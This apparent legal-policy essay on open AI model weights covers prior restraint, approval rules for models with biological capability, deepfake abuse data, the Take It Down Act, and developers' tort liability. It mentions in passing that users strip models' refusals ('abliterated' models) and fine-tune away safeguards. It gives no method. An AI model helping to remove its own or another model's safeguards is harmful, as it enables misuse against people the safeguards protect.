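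The federal government's conduct in 2026 shows why such rules would matter. When export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, officials reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply and did not publicly disclose a specific threat, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A similar order against a planned release of weights would have almost none of *Freedman*'s safeguards. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's response that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

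The later federal system for vetting models had a similar weakness. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its framework and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A secret standard is hard for developers to comply with, and it is hard for judges to check whether officials have applied it fairly. The Cato Institute adds that no statute limits officials to the riskiest uses of AI, so they could punish a company for making a model they consider "too woke".

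That fear is realistic, because a federal judge has found that officials probably used another licensing power in this way. Kunzelman reports in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* that the Federal Communications Commission ordered an early review of eight television stations' licences in April 2026, shortly after a joke by one of ABC's presenters had infuriated President Trump. In November, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review and found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for its speech. Her ruling came about seven months after the order, and an AI company that waited that long for permission might find its model out of date.

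### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. The European Court of Human Rights assesses every restriction on that freedom in much the same way, rather than choosing between strict and intermediate scrutiny. The restriction must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how officials will apply it. It must pursue an aim that Article 10 lists, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a pressing social need, that the authorities give relevant and sufficient reasons for it, and that its burden is proportionate to the aim. The court allows national authorities some discretion in judging necessity, though much less when they restrict political debate.

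A developer might find it easier to bring weights under Article 10 than under the First Amendment. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to use a satellite dish to show a Soviet television channel at a trade fair. The court held that Article 10 covers the means of sending and receiving information as well as the information itself. A developer could argue that weights are a means of receiving information, although *Autronic*, like *Lamont*, concerned material that people had made.

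European law is also less hostile to prior restraint. The leading case, *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), arose after British courts temporarily forbade two newspapers to print what a former British intelligence officer, the author of the memoir *Spycatcher*, had revealed. The Strasbourg court held that Article 10 does not ban prior restraints as such, but judges must examine them with great care. It accepted the restraint up to July 1987, when an American publisher brought out the book. After that the information was no longer secret, so continuing the restraint violated Article 10. On this reasoning, a government could stop the release of a dangerous model without proving the immediate damage that Stewart required, but it would have to reconsider the ban if someone else published an equally capable model.

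A law that merely gave officials discretion would not be enough. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), Turkey had blocked all of Google Sites because one page insulted the memory of Atatürk, and a student lost access to his own site. The court found a violation because Turkish law neither limited such bans tightly nor gave people an effective way to challenge them. A licensing rule for weights would need both tight limits and an effective way to challenge decisions, so Vagle's advice is useful in Europe too, even though he writes about the First Amendment.

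### An approval rule for biological capability

Suppose Congress requires developers to get a federal agency's approval before anyone publishes the weights of certain models. The rule covers any model that, with its safeguards removed, at least doubles a novice's chance of completing specified laboratory steps towards a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. The agency has sixty days to approve the release or go to court, where it must prove its case. Developers may still publish papers about the model and offer it through a service that they monitor.

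The government cannot rely on *Brandenburg*, because the developer urges nobody to attack anyone. It cannot rely on *Rice* or the bomb-making statute either, because the developer does not intend a crime or know of a particular criminal who will use the model. The approval rule may still be constitutional, but Congress needs a different justification for it. Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm fits well, because the threshold concerns a substantial increase in the ability to commit a biological attack. However, the Supreme Court has never adopted that exception.

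The statute would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. Preventing mass death is an important interest, and the threshold has nothing to do with a model's political views. Without releasing these weights, the developer could still publish its ideas, let people use its model in other ways, or release a version trained without the dangerous biological material. The developer's best objection would be that the threshold compares a novice who has the model with one who has no AI. If an equally helpful open model already exists, the statute could block a release that adds almost no danger. Congress could fix this by measuring uplift against what is already available.

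Strict scrutiny would be much harder to pass. A court would almost certainly call the government's interest compelling, but the developer could suggest less restrictive methods, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or prosecuting people who try to make weapons. The government could reply that screening misses some orders and that a prosecution may come after the epidemic has begun. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has accepted rules that are narrowly but not perfectly tailored. The result would depend on how well the government could show that these other methods leave a serious risk.

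*TikTok* would encourage judges to respect the agency's prediction about that risk, though it would not help much if the prediction rested on a poor test. Many models can answer biology exam questions, but a high score does not prove that a novice could use the model to grow a pathogen in a laboratory. The statute's text avoids this problem by referring to laboratory steps, but the agency would still need evidence of what people actually manage to do with the model.

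The statute is most vulnerable to challenge as a prior restraint. A court that applied Stewart's test would probably strike it down, because damage from a release is neither certain nor immediate. An attacker would have to obtain the model, buy materials and spend months in a laboratory, and might fail at any stage. The government would argue that Stewart was writing about newspapers and that *Freedman* is the better precedent for a licence with a deadline and a hearing. It could also cite *Progressive*, but a temporary order from a single trial judge is weak support.

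Even under *Freedman*, sixty days may not give the agency enough time to test a model, yet may still be too long for the developer to wait. A censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but a proper trial with novices in a laboratory may take months. The agency could finish sooner by using written tests, but then it would struggle to prove in court that the results predict real attacks. It might also want to keep some evidence secret so that people could not learn from the hearing how to make the pathogen. Congress could reduce the delay by requiring developers to begin the trials before they finish training, although further training might change the results.

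Congress could instead drop the licence and make it a crime to release a model above the threshold. That would avoid most of the law on prior restraint, since the state would punish developers only after publication. But developers would have to judge whether their models were above the threshold, and could go to prison for an honest mistake unless the law required proof that they knew the model was above it. If they did release such a model, criminals would have the weights before any trial began.

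## Punishing the people who misuse a model

A government that does not restrict the release of model weights can still punish anyone who uses a model to hurt someone. American law already forbids fraud, hacking, extortion, making biological weapons and distributing child sexual abuse images, whatever tool the criminal uses. Supporters of this approach argue that it punishes the guilty, but restricting release also burdens novelists and small companies that mean no harm. An official who blocks a release must also predict how millions of people might use the model, whereas a prosecutor must prove what a particular person did.

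### The case for existing law

FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that the law already deals with fraud, forgery, defamation, discrimination and election interference, whether or not anyone used AI, because liability belongs to the person who broke the law and not to the tool. FIRE wants officials to start with those laws and fill any real gap with a narrow rule about specific conduct. It fears that broader rules would push developers to suppress lawful answers or limit what their models can do.

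In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, his testimony to Kentucky legislators, FIRE's legislative counsel Coleman (2026) also argues that laws which don't mention a particular technology are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, and that agencies can adapt them more easily as AI changes. He cites a federal court that struck down California's law on election deepfakes.

FIRE's argument about state bills on chatbots, deepfakes and AI in general extends easily to open weights, because a fraudster is equally responsible whether he uses a downloaded model or a hosted one. But FIRE's list of harms doesn't include weapons or attacks on hospitals. It consists mostly of wrongs whose victims survive and can go to court.

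Existing law can also become less effective against a crime it fully covers. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, which opposes most new AI rules, accepts that AI can make fraud, extortion and stalking cheaper and larger in scale. If a crime becomes cheaper to commit and police funding doesn't increase, each offender is less likely to be punished, even with the same statute and sentence.

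### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell devised a way to decide when penalties after the fact are enough. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability lets people act and makes them pay for any harm they cause, while safety regulation tells them in advance what precautions to take. He thought the choice depended on four conditions:

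1. Who knows more about the risk. If the people who create it know more than the authorities, liability works well because they can choose the precautions that suit their own case.
2. Whether the wrongdoer can pay. Someone who owns $10,000 loses no more by causing $1 billion of damage than by causing $1 million, so he has no financial reason to avoid the larger loss.
3. Whether the wrongdoer may escape suit, for instance because the victims cannot tell who harmed them.
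4. What each system costs to run. Courts deal with people who have caused harm, while a regulator must also check the many who never will.

Liability deters less when the person responsible can't pay in full and might not be successfully sued. Suppose an activity has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $1 million. The person responsible owns $2 million, and his victims have a 50% chance of successfully suing him. He expects to pay 1% × 50% × $2 million, or $10,000, so he has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing a loss expected to be a hundred times as large. Lawyers call someone who can't pay in full "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that companies can be judgment proof too.

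Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for the risks behind ordinary lawsuits, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct restrictions as well. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he found that neither liability nor regulation is better in general. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability is weaker when those who cause harm might escape suit or be unable to pay, so a society usually does best to use both. This counts against treating restricted release and free release with penalties for misuse as the only two options.

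His theory is about accidents and damages, so it needs some adjustment for crimes committed with AI. Prison can deter people who have no money, which partly solves the problem of inability to pay. But sentences can't keep increasing with the harm, because a murderer who kills ten thousand people can't serve more than one lifetime in prison. A restriction on release would also fall on the developer, who is not the criminal. Developers could also be sued, though such suits have their own difficulties.

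### A fraudster, a ransomware group, a lone attacker and a state

The argument for relying on existing law applies well to a fraudster who uses a model to write convincing letters that appear to come from a victim's bank. He knows he is lying, and no regulator could have identified him when the developer released the weights. A court can jail him and order him to repay what he has left. He may escape punishment, because many victims never report small losses and a model lets him approach more people. But a bank refund can cover a victim's loss. Blocking a general-purpose model to stop him would deprive honest users of a great deal, and he could probably write his letters with a weaker one.

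A ransomware group locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. If its members live in a country that will not arrest or extradite them, American prosecutors can charge them but seldom put them on trial. The group may be rich, but courts have trouble reaching its money. Investigators can sometimes seize its servers or cryptocurrency, which raises the group's costs but doesn't reliably deter it. A company with insurance and good backups can recover from most such attacks, but if a hospital's computers fail and a patient dies, no later conviction or payment can repair the loss.

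Penalties are least effective against a lone attacker who is willing to die, because he expects neither to stand trial nor to pay damages. Shavell's condition about knowledge also favours regulation, because government scientists probably know more than most downloaders about which laboratory skills are dangerous. It is less clear whether the cost of running the system favours regulation. Checking the few most capable models might be fairly cheap for the agency, but refusing to approve one for release would also deprive many honest users of it.

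A hostile state may have the money to pay damages, but foreign courts can rarely make it pay and cannot imprison it. Other countries may deter it with sanctions or the threat of force, and criminal law adds little to these. Restricting the release of weights may not help much either, because a rich state can train its own model or try to steal one. A poor state with few engineers would gain more from open weights.

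Deterrence is most likely to work when the police can find the offender and someone can repair the damage. Most frauds against individuals do damage that can be repaired, even when the police cannot find the offender. After an engineered epidemic, both may be impossible, and a harsher sentence would not change that. Anyone who wants to leave every release unrestricted must show either that open models add little to this danger or that the law can act before the attack.

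### Crimes that come before the harm

Criminal law punishes people for preparing some harms. The federal statute on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. 175, allows a life sentence for anyone who develops or acquires a pathogen for use as a weapon, and the same penalty applies to attempts and conspiracies. A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers possession of a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. Prosecutors need not prove that the owner planned an attack. Because these laws let the police arrest people before they have finished preparing, they can stop even someone who is willing to die and is not deterred by the threat of prison.

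The law can stop a person from using a model to cause harm only if somebody notices him in time. An attempt generally requires a substantial step towards the crime, so a person who has only asked a model some questions may not have committed one. A conspiracy requires at least two people. In a plot to use a pathogen, a possession charge may become available so late that the police have only days to act.

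Police often learn of plots from accomplices, suppliers or worried relatives. The provider of a closed model can also warn the police, as Anthropic has done, but no provider can do so when someone runs an open model on a private computer. A plotter who uses an open model must still buy equipment and materials, which gives the police other chances to find him. But if the model corrects his mistakes, he might not need to consult an expert who could have reported him.

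Hacking leaves police less time to intervene, since an AI agent may need only hours to go from finding a flaw to exploiting it. In that case, a law against attempted hacking is useful mainly for punishing failed attacks, though it can also lead police to a group before its next attack.

A legislature could go further and make it a crime to possess certain models. Britain has done this for models built to make child abuse images. Its law is one of several that have followed the spread of sexual deepfakes.

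### How common sexual deepfakes are

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake sexual image of a real person, usually made without that person's consent. Open image models play a documented part in this abuse, so it is a practical test of the existing-law argument. It also meets the standard in Nvidia's letter, whose signatories asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied image models that people had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. They also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open models, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, 96% of whom were women. Not every target was famous,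 and one person whom an uploader had called a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Online guides suggested that 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a powerful home computer could be enough to make such a model.

These figures count models and downloads, not images, and anyone who has downloaded a model can make any number of images in private. The researchers did not run the models, for ethical reasons. About 15% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit tag, but Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders hide a sexual purpose to get around the sites' rules. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux came out, which suggests that a better open model led to more misuse, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

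Counts of child abuse images come mainly from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts look for them online. IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic abuse in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that 3,443 of these were videos, up from 13 in 2024, but cautions that the total depends partly on where analysts look. In the first half of 2026, analysts found 6,310 AI-generated images, more than the 4,512 found in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

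AI still accounts for a small part of what the IWF handles. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds, so about one report in 635 contained such material. But one report can contain many images, and none of these counts separates open models from closed ones.

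### The Take It Down Act and its first results

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of a real person without consent, or to threaten to, whether the image is authentic or AI-generated. The publisher must have intended or caused harm if the victim is an adult (Friedman & Ranzenhofer, *Is It A Crime To Generate Online Sexually Explicit Deepfakes?*), but an intention to abuse, harass or arouse is enough if the victim is a child. These offences do not cover a person who makes a deepfake of an adult and shows it to nobody, or a developer who publishes the model that made it.

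Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement, and the maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came in April 2026. James Strahler, an Ohio man, had sent real and AI-generated nude images to at least six women and posted more than 700 images on a website for child abuse material. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he admitted cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years. Only the forgery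 charge came from the Act, so prosecutors relied heavily on older laws, much as FIRE recommends.

His record is less encouraging about deterrence. Hindustan Times' *Melania Trump hails first conviction in US under Take It Down Act* reports that a local court had charged him over similar conduct in January 2025 and that he was on pre-trial release when the federal charges followed in June. The Justice Department dates his messages from December 2024 to June 2025, so he apparently carried on after the first charge. The older laws had not stopped him, and the new Act could hardly have deterred him because Trump signed it only in May 2025.

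Investigators found Strahler because one of his victims reported threatening messages. In another Ohio case, described in the Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI*, they started with reports about a man's activity on the messaging app Kik and used existing law on child abuse images. Both men drew attention by communicating with other people. Someone who keeps such images to himself can also be charged with possession, but only if the police have a reason to search. *Stanley v. Georgia*, which protected a man's possession of obscene films at home, may make private possession harder to punish when the images show no real child.

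Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. The Justice Department did not name them, so the case does not show whether open weights made a difference. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) quotes Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, who says it is extremely hard to learn which service an offender used without access to his devices or browser history. She explains that early users had to install a model themselves, but users can now pay a website a dollar or less. When investigators get one site closed, others replace it.

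Many offenders are also hard to deter. The lawyer Matthew Faranda-Diedrich told the same reporters that in most of his cases the victims and perpetrators were aged 14 to 16. Teenagers rarely have the money to pay damages and may not know the criminal penalties, and few people would want to give a 14-year-old a sentence like Strahler's. Faranda-Diedrich wants schools to teach pupils about the harm and to call the police sooner.

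The operators of "nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are easier to deter with fines than a man bent on revenge, because they want income. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a law firm's guide for victims, says that by April 2026 people had downloaded nudify apps 483 million times and the apps had earned more than $122 million. The FTC warned 12 nudify sites in May, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), though its letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. In June the Justice Department seized several web addresses used to publish sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

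It is too early to tell whether any of this has reduced the abuse. The IWF's count rose in the first half of 2026, but the removal duty applied to American websites for only six weeks of that period, and the IWF also searches non-American sites.

### From the user to the tool

Some legislators have concluded that they must also act against the tools. The Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* quotes a British minister announcing an offence of possessing, supplying or modifying an AI model trained or adapted to generate child abuse images. Pandey gives the maximum sentence as five years. The police can use such a law before anyone has made an image. It resembles Volokh's exception for publications with virtually no lawful use, and it does not cover general-purpose image models.

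Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) says society should shun such apps but considers the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The dispute illustrates FIRE's warning that a law aimed at a tool can easily restrict lawful expression too.

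The European Union has also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to its AI rules, effective 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Act regulates those who supply and deploy AI systems, so the bans add to national criminal laws against the people who share the images. There is no enforcement record yet.

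Websites that host models can act faster than courts. Hawkins and colleagues found that Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, as long as the sample pictures on the model's page were decent. Its rules on child abuse images were stricter. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making such images, and the researchers found no model on the site designed to produce photorealistic pictures of children.

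Penalties for offenders and rules for hosts are the main remedies left for Stable Diffusion and Flux. The developer of a new image model can also leave sexual images out of the training data. An offender would then have to fine-tune the model to produce such images, or find someone who had already done so.

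## Holding the developer liable for others' misuse

If the police cannot find the person who misused a model, or that person cannot pay, the victims may want to sue the developer that released the weights. In most such suits they would not have to prove that the developer intended any harm. Such liability is a compromise between banning releases and leaving them unrestricted, since a developer can publish without permission but may have to pay damages if it was careless.

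*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone's 2026 article for FIRE, cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. The main ones, listed in Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concern services that developers host themselves. No victim appears to have sued a developer over a crime that someone committed with its open weights. Getty Images did sue Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, but over copyright. The closest comparison may be the wrongful death claims against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, described in Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. The plaintiffs allege that the gunman planned the shooting with ChatGPT's help.

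### Negligence and the criminal in between

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure caused her injury. The duty is easiest to establish for physical harm. Courts generally expect people not to expose others to foreseeable injury, and Ramakrishnan points out that this can include injury by a criminal they enable. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the widow of a man who died in the 2001 anthrax attacks claimed that the anthrax came from a government laboratory. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse.

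Courts make exceptions for ordinary commerce. A car dealer has no duty to find out whether a customer holds a driving licence, although some unlicensed buyers will injure people. When a judge rules that there is no duty, the case ends before a jury can consider whether the defendant was careless. The developer of a general-purpose model would compare itself to the car dealer. That comparison is fair for most models, but it would be much less convincing if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

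The developer might also argue that the criminal caused the injury by freely choosing to inflict it. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, this defence fails if the defendant's conduct was careless because it made that crime likely. If a developer should have withheld a model because terrorists might use it, the developer cannot rely on this defence when a terrorist uses it.

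Tone argues that a developer has much less reason to foresee a particular bombing than the publisher of a guide to blowing up a named building does. That is true, but a negligence claim usually requires the defendant to have foreseen the kind of harm, not the particular criminal. Tone accepts that repeated warnings about a model would help a plaintiff show that harm was foreseeable, though he thinks the burden on free speech should still weigh against recognising a duty of care.

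The developer's own tests could provide such a warning, and a victim could later use the results against the company. This may discourage companies from looking hard for dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst features of relying on lawsuits, because society depends on developers to discover these risks. Careful testing also helps a company show that it took reasonable care, but a company that expects bad results may prefer not to test.

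Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability, thinks negligence law has a deeper flaw. Courts ask whether the defendant took proper precautions, he argues, but not whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. That would matter greatly for open weights, because the developer can do little to control them after release, so the main precaution may be not to release them. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do hold people negligent for doing something too dangerous to do at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Negligence would be harder to prove for a model with many good uses than for a drug with none, but a jury could still find that the model's dangers outweighed its benefits.

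Proving which model a criminal used would often be harder than proving that the developer was careless. A hosted service can keep records of what each user asked, whereas the developer of an open model usually has none. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse reason to release weights openly, which is the riskier choice. A negligence rule partly offsets this incentive, since a jury may decide that releasing the weights was itself careless.

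Courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs with similar problems of proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let women seek damages from several makers of a harmful drug in proportion to each maker's market share, because the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The method would be hard to apply to AI. The pills were essentially the same, but models differ greatly in what they can do, and nobody has a reliable count of how often people use each one.

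Negligence law would also do little for many of the people most often harmed by AI crime, because it usually awards no damages for purely financial or emotional harm. A woman who loses her savings to fraud, or whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, would struggle to recover anything from even a careless developer.

### When someone removes the safeguards

A developer may argue that its model was safe until a criminal removed the refusals. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety guard of a moulding machine, and a young worker injured his hand by reaching through it. New York's highest court rejected his claim that the manufacturer had sold a defective machine. It held that a manufacturer need not design safety features that nobody can bypass.

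An AI developer would rely heavily on that reasoning, but the comparison is not exact. The factory altered a single machine, whereas one person who removes a model's refusals can post the altered model for anyone to use. The alteration is also predictable, since users have labelled thousands of models on Hugging Face "abliterated". In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same New York court held that the maker of a meat grinder could be liable for failing to warn users of the danger of removing its guard, if it could foresee that they would remove it. However, a warning that might protect a worker using a grinder would not stop someone who removes a model's safeguards in order to hurt people.

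The plaintiff would therefore do better to argue that the developer was careless to release a model whose safeguards anyone could remove. She might show that the developer never tested the model with its refusals trained away, or that it could have left dangerous material out of the training data. Ramakrishnan warns that such testing has limits, because people may discover the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release.

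Courts should treat useful modifications differently. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that receives a model's weights, fine-tunes them carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and misdiagnoses a patient. He thinks the university may be liable, but the original developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Otherwise developers would hesitate to let anyone adapt their models.

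In any of these cases the plaintiff must still show that the injury would not have happened without the release. If the attacker would have succeeded with another open model or a search engine, the developer's carelessness did not cause the injury in the usual legal sense. The developer can therefore also use the fourth premise of the case for free release, that release adds little to what attackers already have, as a defence in court.

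### Books, charts and free downloads

Some product liability claims do not require the plaintiff to prove carelessness. If a car's accelerator sticks because of a manufacturing fault, for example, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. To use this law against the developer of an open model, a victim must first show that the weights are a product.

The leading precedent on liability for information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people gathered and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim against the publisher, reasoning that a book's paper and binding may be a product but the ideas in it are not. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

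The Ninth Circuit distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, because a pilot uses it as a tool, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might be a product if it failed to do what its designers intended.

Winter is therefore awkward for anyone who defends weights as both speech and useful software. A chatbot that wrongly describes a mushroom resembles the encyclopedia, while an agent that operates a computer is closer to the compass. Tone accepts that the First Amendment may apply less to what AI systems do than to what they tell people. But the court's remark about software concerned programs that fail, and a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital may be working as its developer built it to. The plaintiff would have to argue that the design was defective because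 it made such help too easy to get.

Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases try to avoid *Winter* by attacking the design of the service instead of its words. This worked at an early stage in *Garcia*, where Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Tone is sceptical of the distinction and cites a suit that blamed Netflix's recommendation system for a girl's suicide after she watched a series about suicide. The judge in that case dismissed it because there would have been no claim without the content.

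Free weights raise a further difficulty, because product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products commercially. A company can distribute something commercially without charging for it. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer might qualify if it gave away weights to increase demand for something else it sells. Moonshot would be a plausible example, since it sells access to K3. A university that posted weights purely for research would almost certainly not qualify, though it could still be liable for negligence.

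Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this might make the wrong people liable. Everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a university's model could be liable for flaws he had no way to discover.

### Why aiding and abetting rarely fits

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services but did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated Islamic State's supporters like any other users, and had not consciously taken part in the attack or tried to make it succeed.

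The Court applied similar reasoning to gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew sold guns to traffickers. The justices unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. It had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and indifference to what some dealers did was not enough. Mexico also complained that criminals could easily deface the guns' serial numbers, but the Court said that failing to improve the design did not make the manufacturers accomplices.

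Developers of open models could quote that answer when plaintiffs complain about removable safeguards. Their position is weaker than Twitter's in one respect, because publishing weights is a deliberate act and not a failure to remove something. But a developer who publishes the same file for everyone has not joined any particular user's crime. Paladin, the publisher of the murder manual, had conceded that it intended to help murderers, and the Fourth Circuit thought a jury could also infer this from the book itself. A general-purpose model gives a jury much less reason to infer that intent. The claim would fit someone who removes a model's refusals and offers it to a gang that he knows is planning an attack.

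### A developer with too little to lose

Negligence is therefore the most promising claim against a developer, but even a developer certain to lose in court might not be careful enough, because, as Shavell pointed out, a company may be unable to pay in full. A hypothetical case shows how large this effect can be. A developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. It could reduce the chance to 0.2% by spending $100 million on a precaution, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and retraining the model. The developer has $2 billion, and a court would make it pay all of that if the harm occurred.

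| | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 1% × $50 billion = $500 million | 1% × $2 billion = $20 million |
| With the precaution | 0.2% × $50 billion = $100 million | 0.2% × $2 billion = $4 million |
| Saving | $400 million | $16 million |

Society would gain four times what the precaution costs, but the developer would spend $100 million to save itself $16 million. If it cares only about money, it will decline unless it has at least $12.5 billion at stake.

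This calculation assumes strict liability, meaning the developer pays whether or not it was careful. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better when a company might go bankrupt, because a careful company can escape liability altogether. In the example, a developer that avoided liability by taking the $100 million precaution would save the full $20 million, which is still far too little to justify the expense.

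His argument is stronger when a precaution makes a disaster smaller rather than less likely. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that must choose between a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage and a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster, since either would ruin it. Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

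The largest American developers have much more than $2 billion to lose, so the threat of damages could influence them even when the potential harm is $50 billion. It would have less influence on a start-up. A Chinese developer may have plenty of money but few assets in the United States, and American plaintiffs would have great difficulty collecting damages in China.

### Insurance and punitive damages

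Compulsory insurance could correct the incentive even for developers that couldn't pay the damages themselves. If the developer in the example had to insure against the whole $50 billion, a fair premium would be about $500 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, so taking the precaution would save the developer money. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests requiring such insurance for advanced systems. In the Berkman Klein Center's February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he proposed that the required cover should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, which would spare most small developers.

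An insurer might refuse to sell a $50 billion policy for a risk nobody knows how to estimate. Open weights make the estimate harder. The provider of a hosted model can charge risky customers more or close their accounts, and its insurer can require it to do so. The developer of an open model can do neither, so its insurer must judge the whole risk before release. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) therefore treats the availability of insurance as one guide to how much liability is reasonable.

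Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large to compensate in practice. He explains in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, that such a disaster might bankrupt the company or even stop the courts from working. He would make developers pay for these risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes that if a model does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the company should pay for that risk as well as for the harm.

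For example, the same invented developer's release causes $500 million of expected harm, but the developer stands to lose only $20 million of that and can ignore the other $480 million. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a criminal will use the model in a smaller attack that reveals the same danger. A punitive award of $1.2 billion in that case would add $480 million to the developer's expected costs. If the precaution also cut the chance of the smaller attack to 8%, it would save the developer $384 million in expected punitive damages, on top of the original $16 million. The developer would then save the full $400 million and would pay for the precaution.

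The method fails if the smaller attacks are too rare. If the chance of one were 10%, the award would have to be $4.8 billion, more than the developer has. In another post for LawAI, Weil acknowledges that liability works poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller incidents. An engineered epidemic may be such a catastrophe, since a failed attempt might leave nothing for a court to examine. He also concedes, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the smaller incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the award on how closely the two risks are correlated, but a jury would find that very hard to judge.

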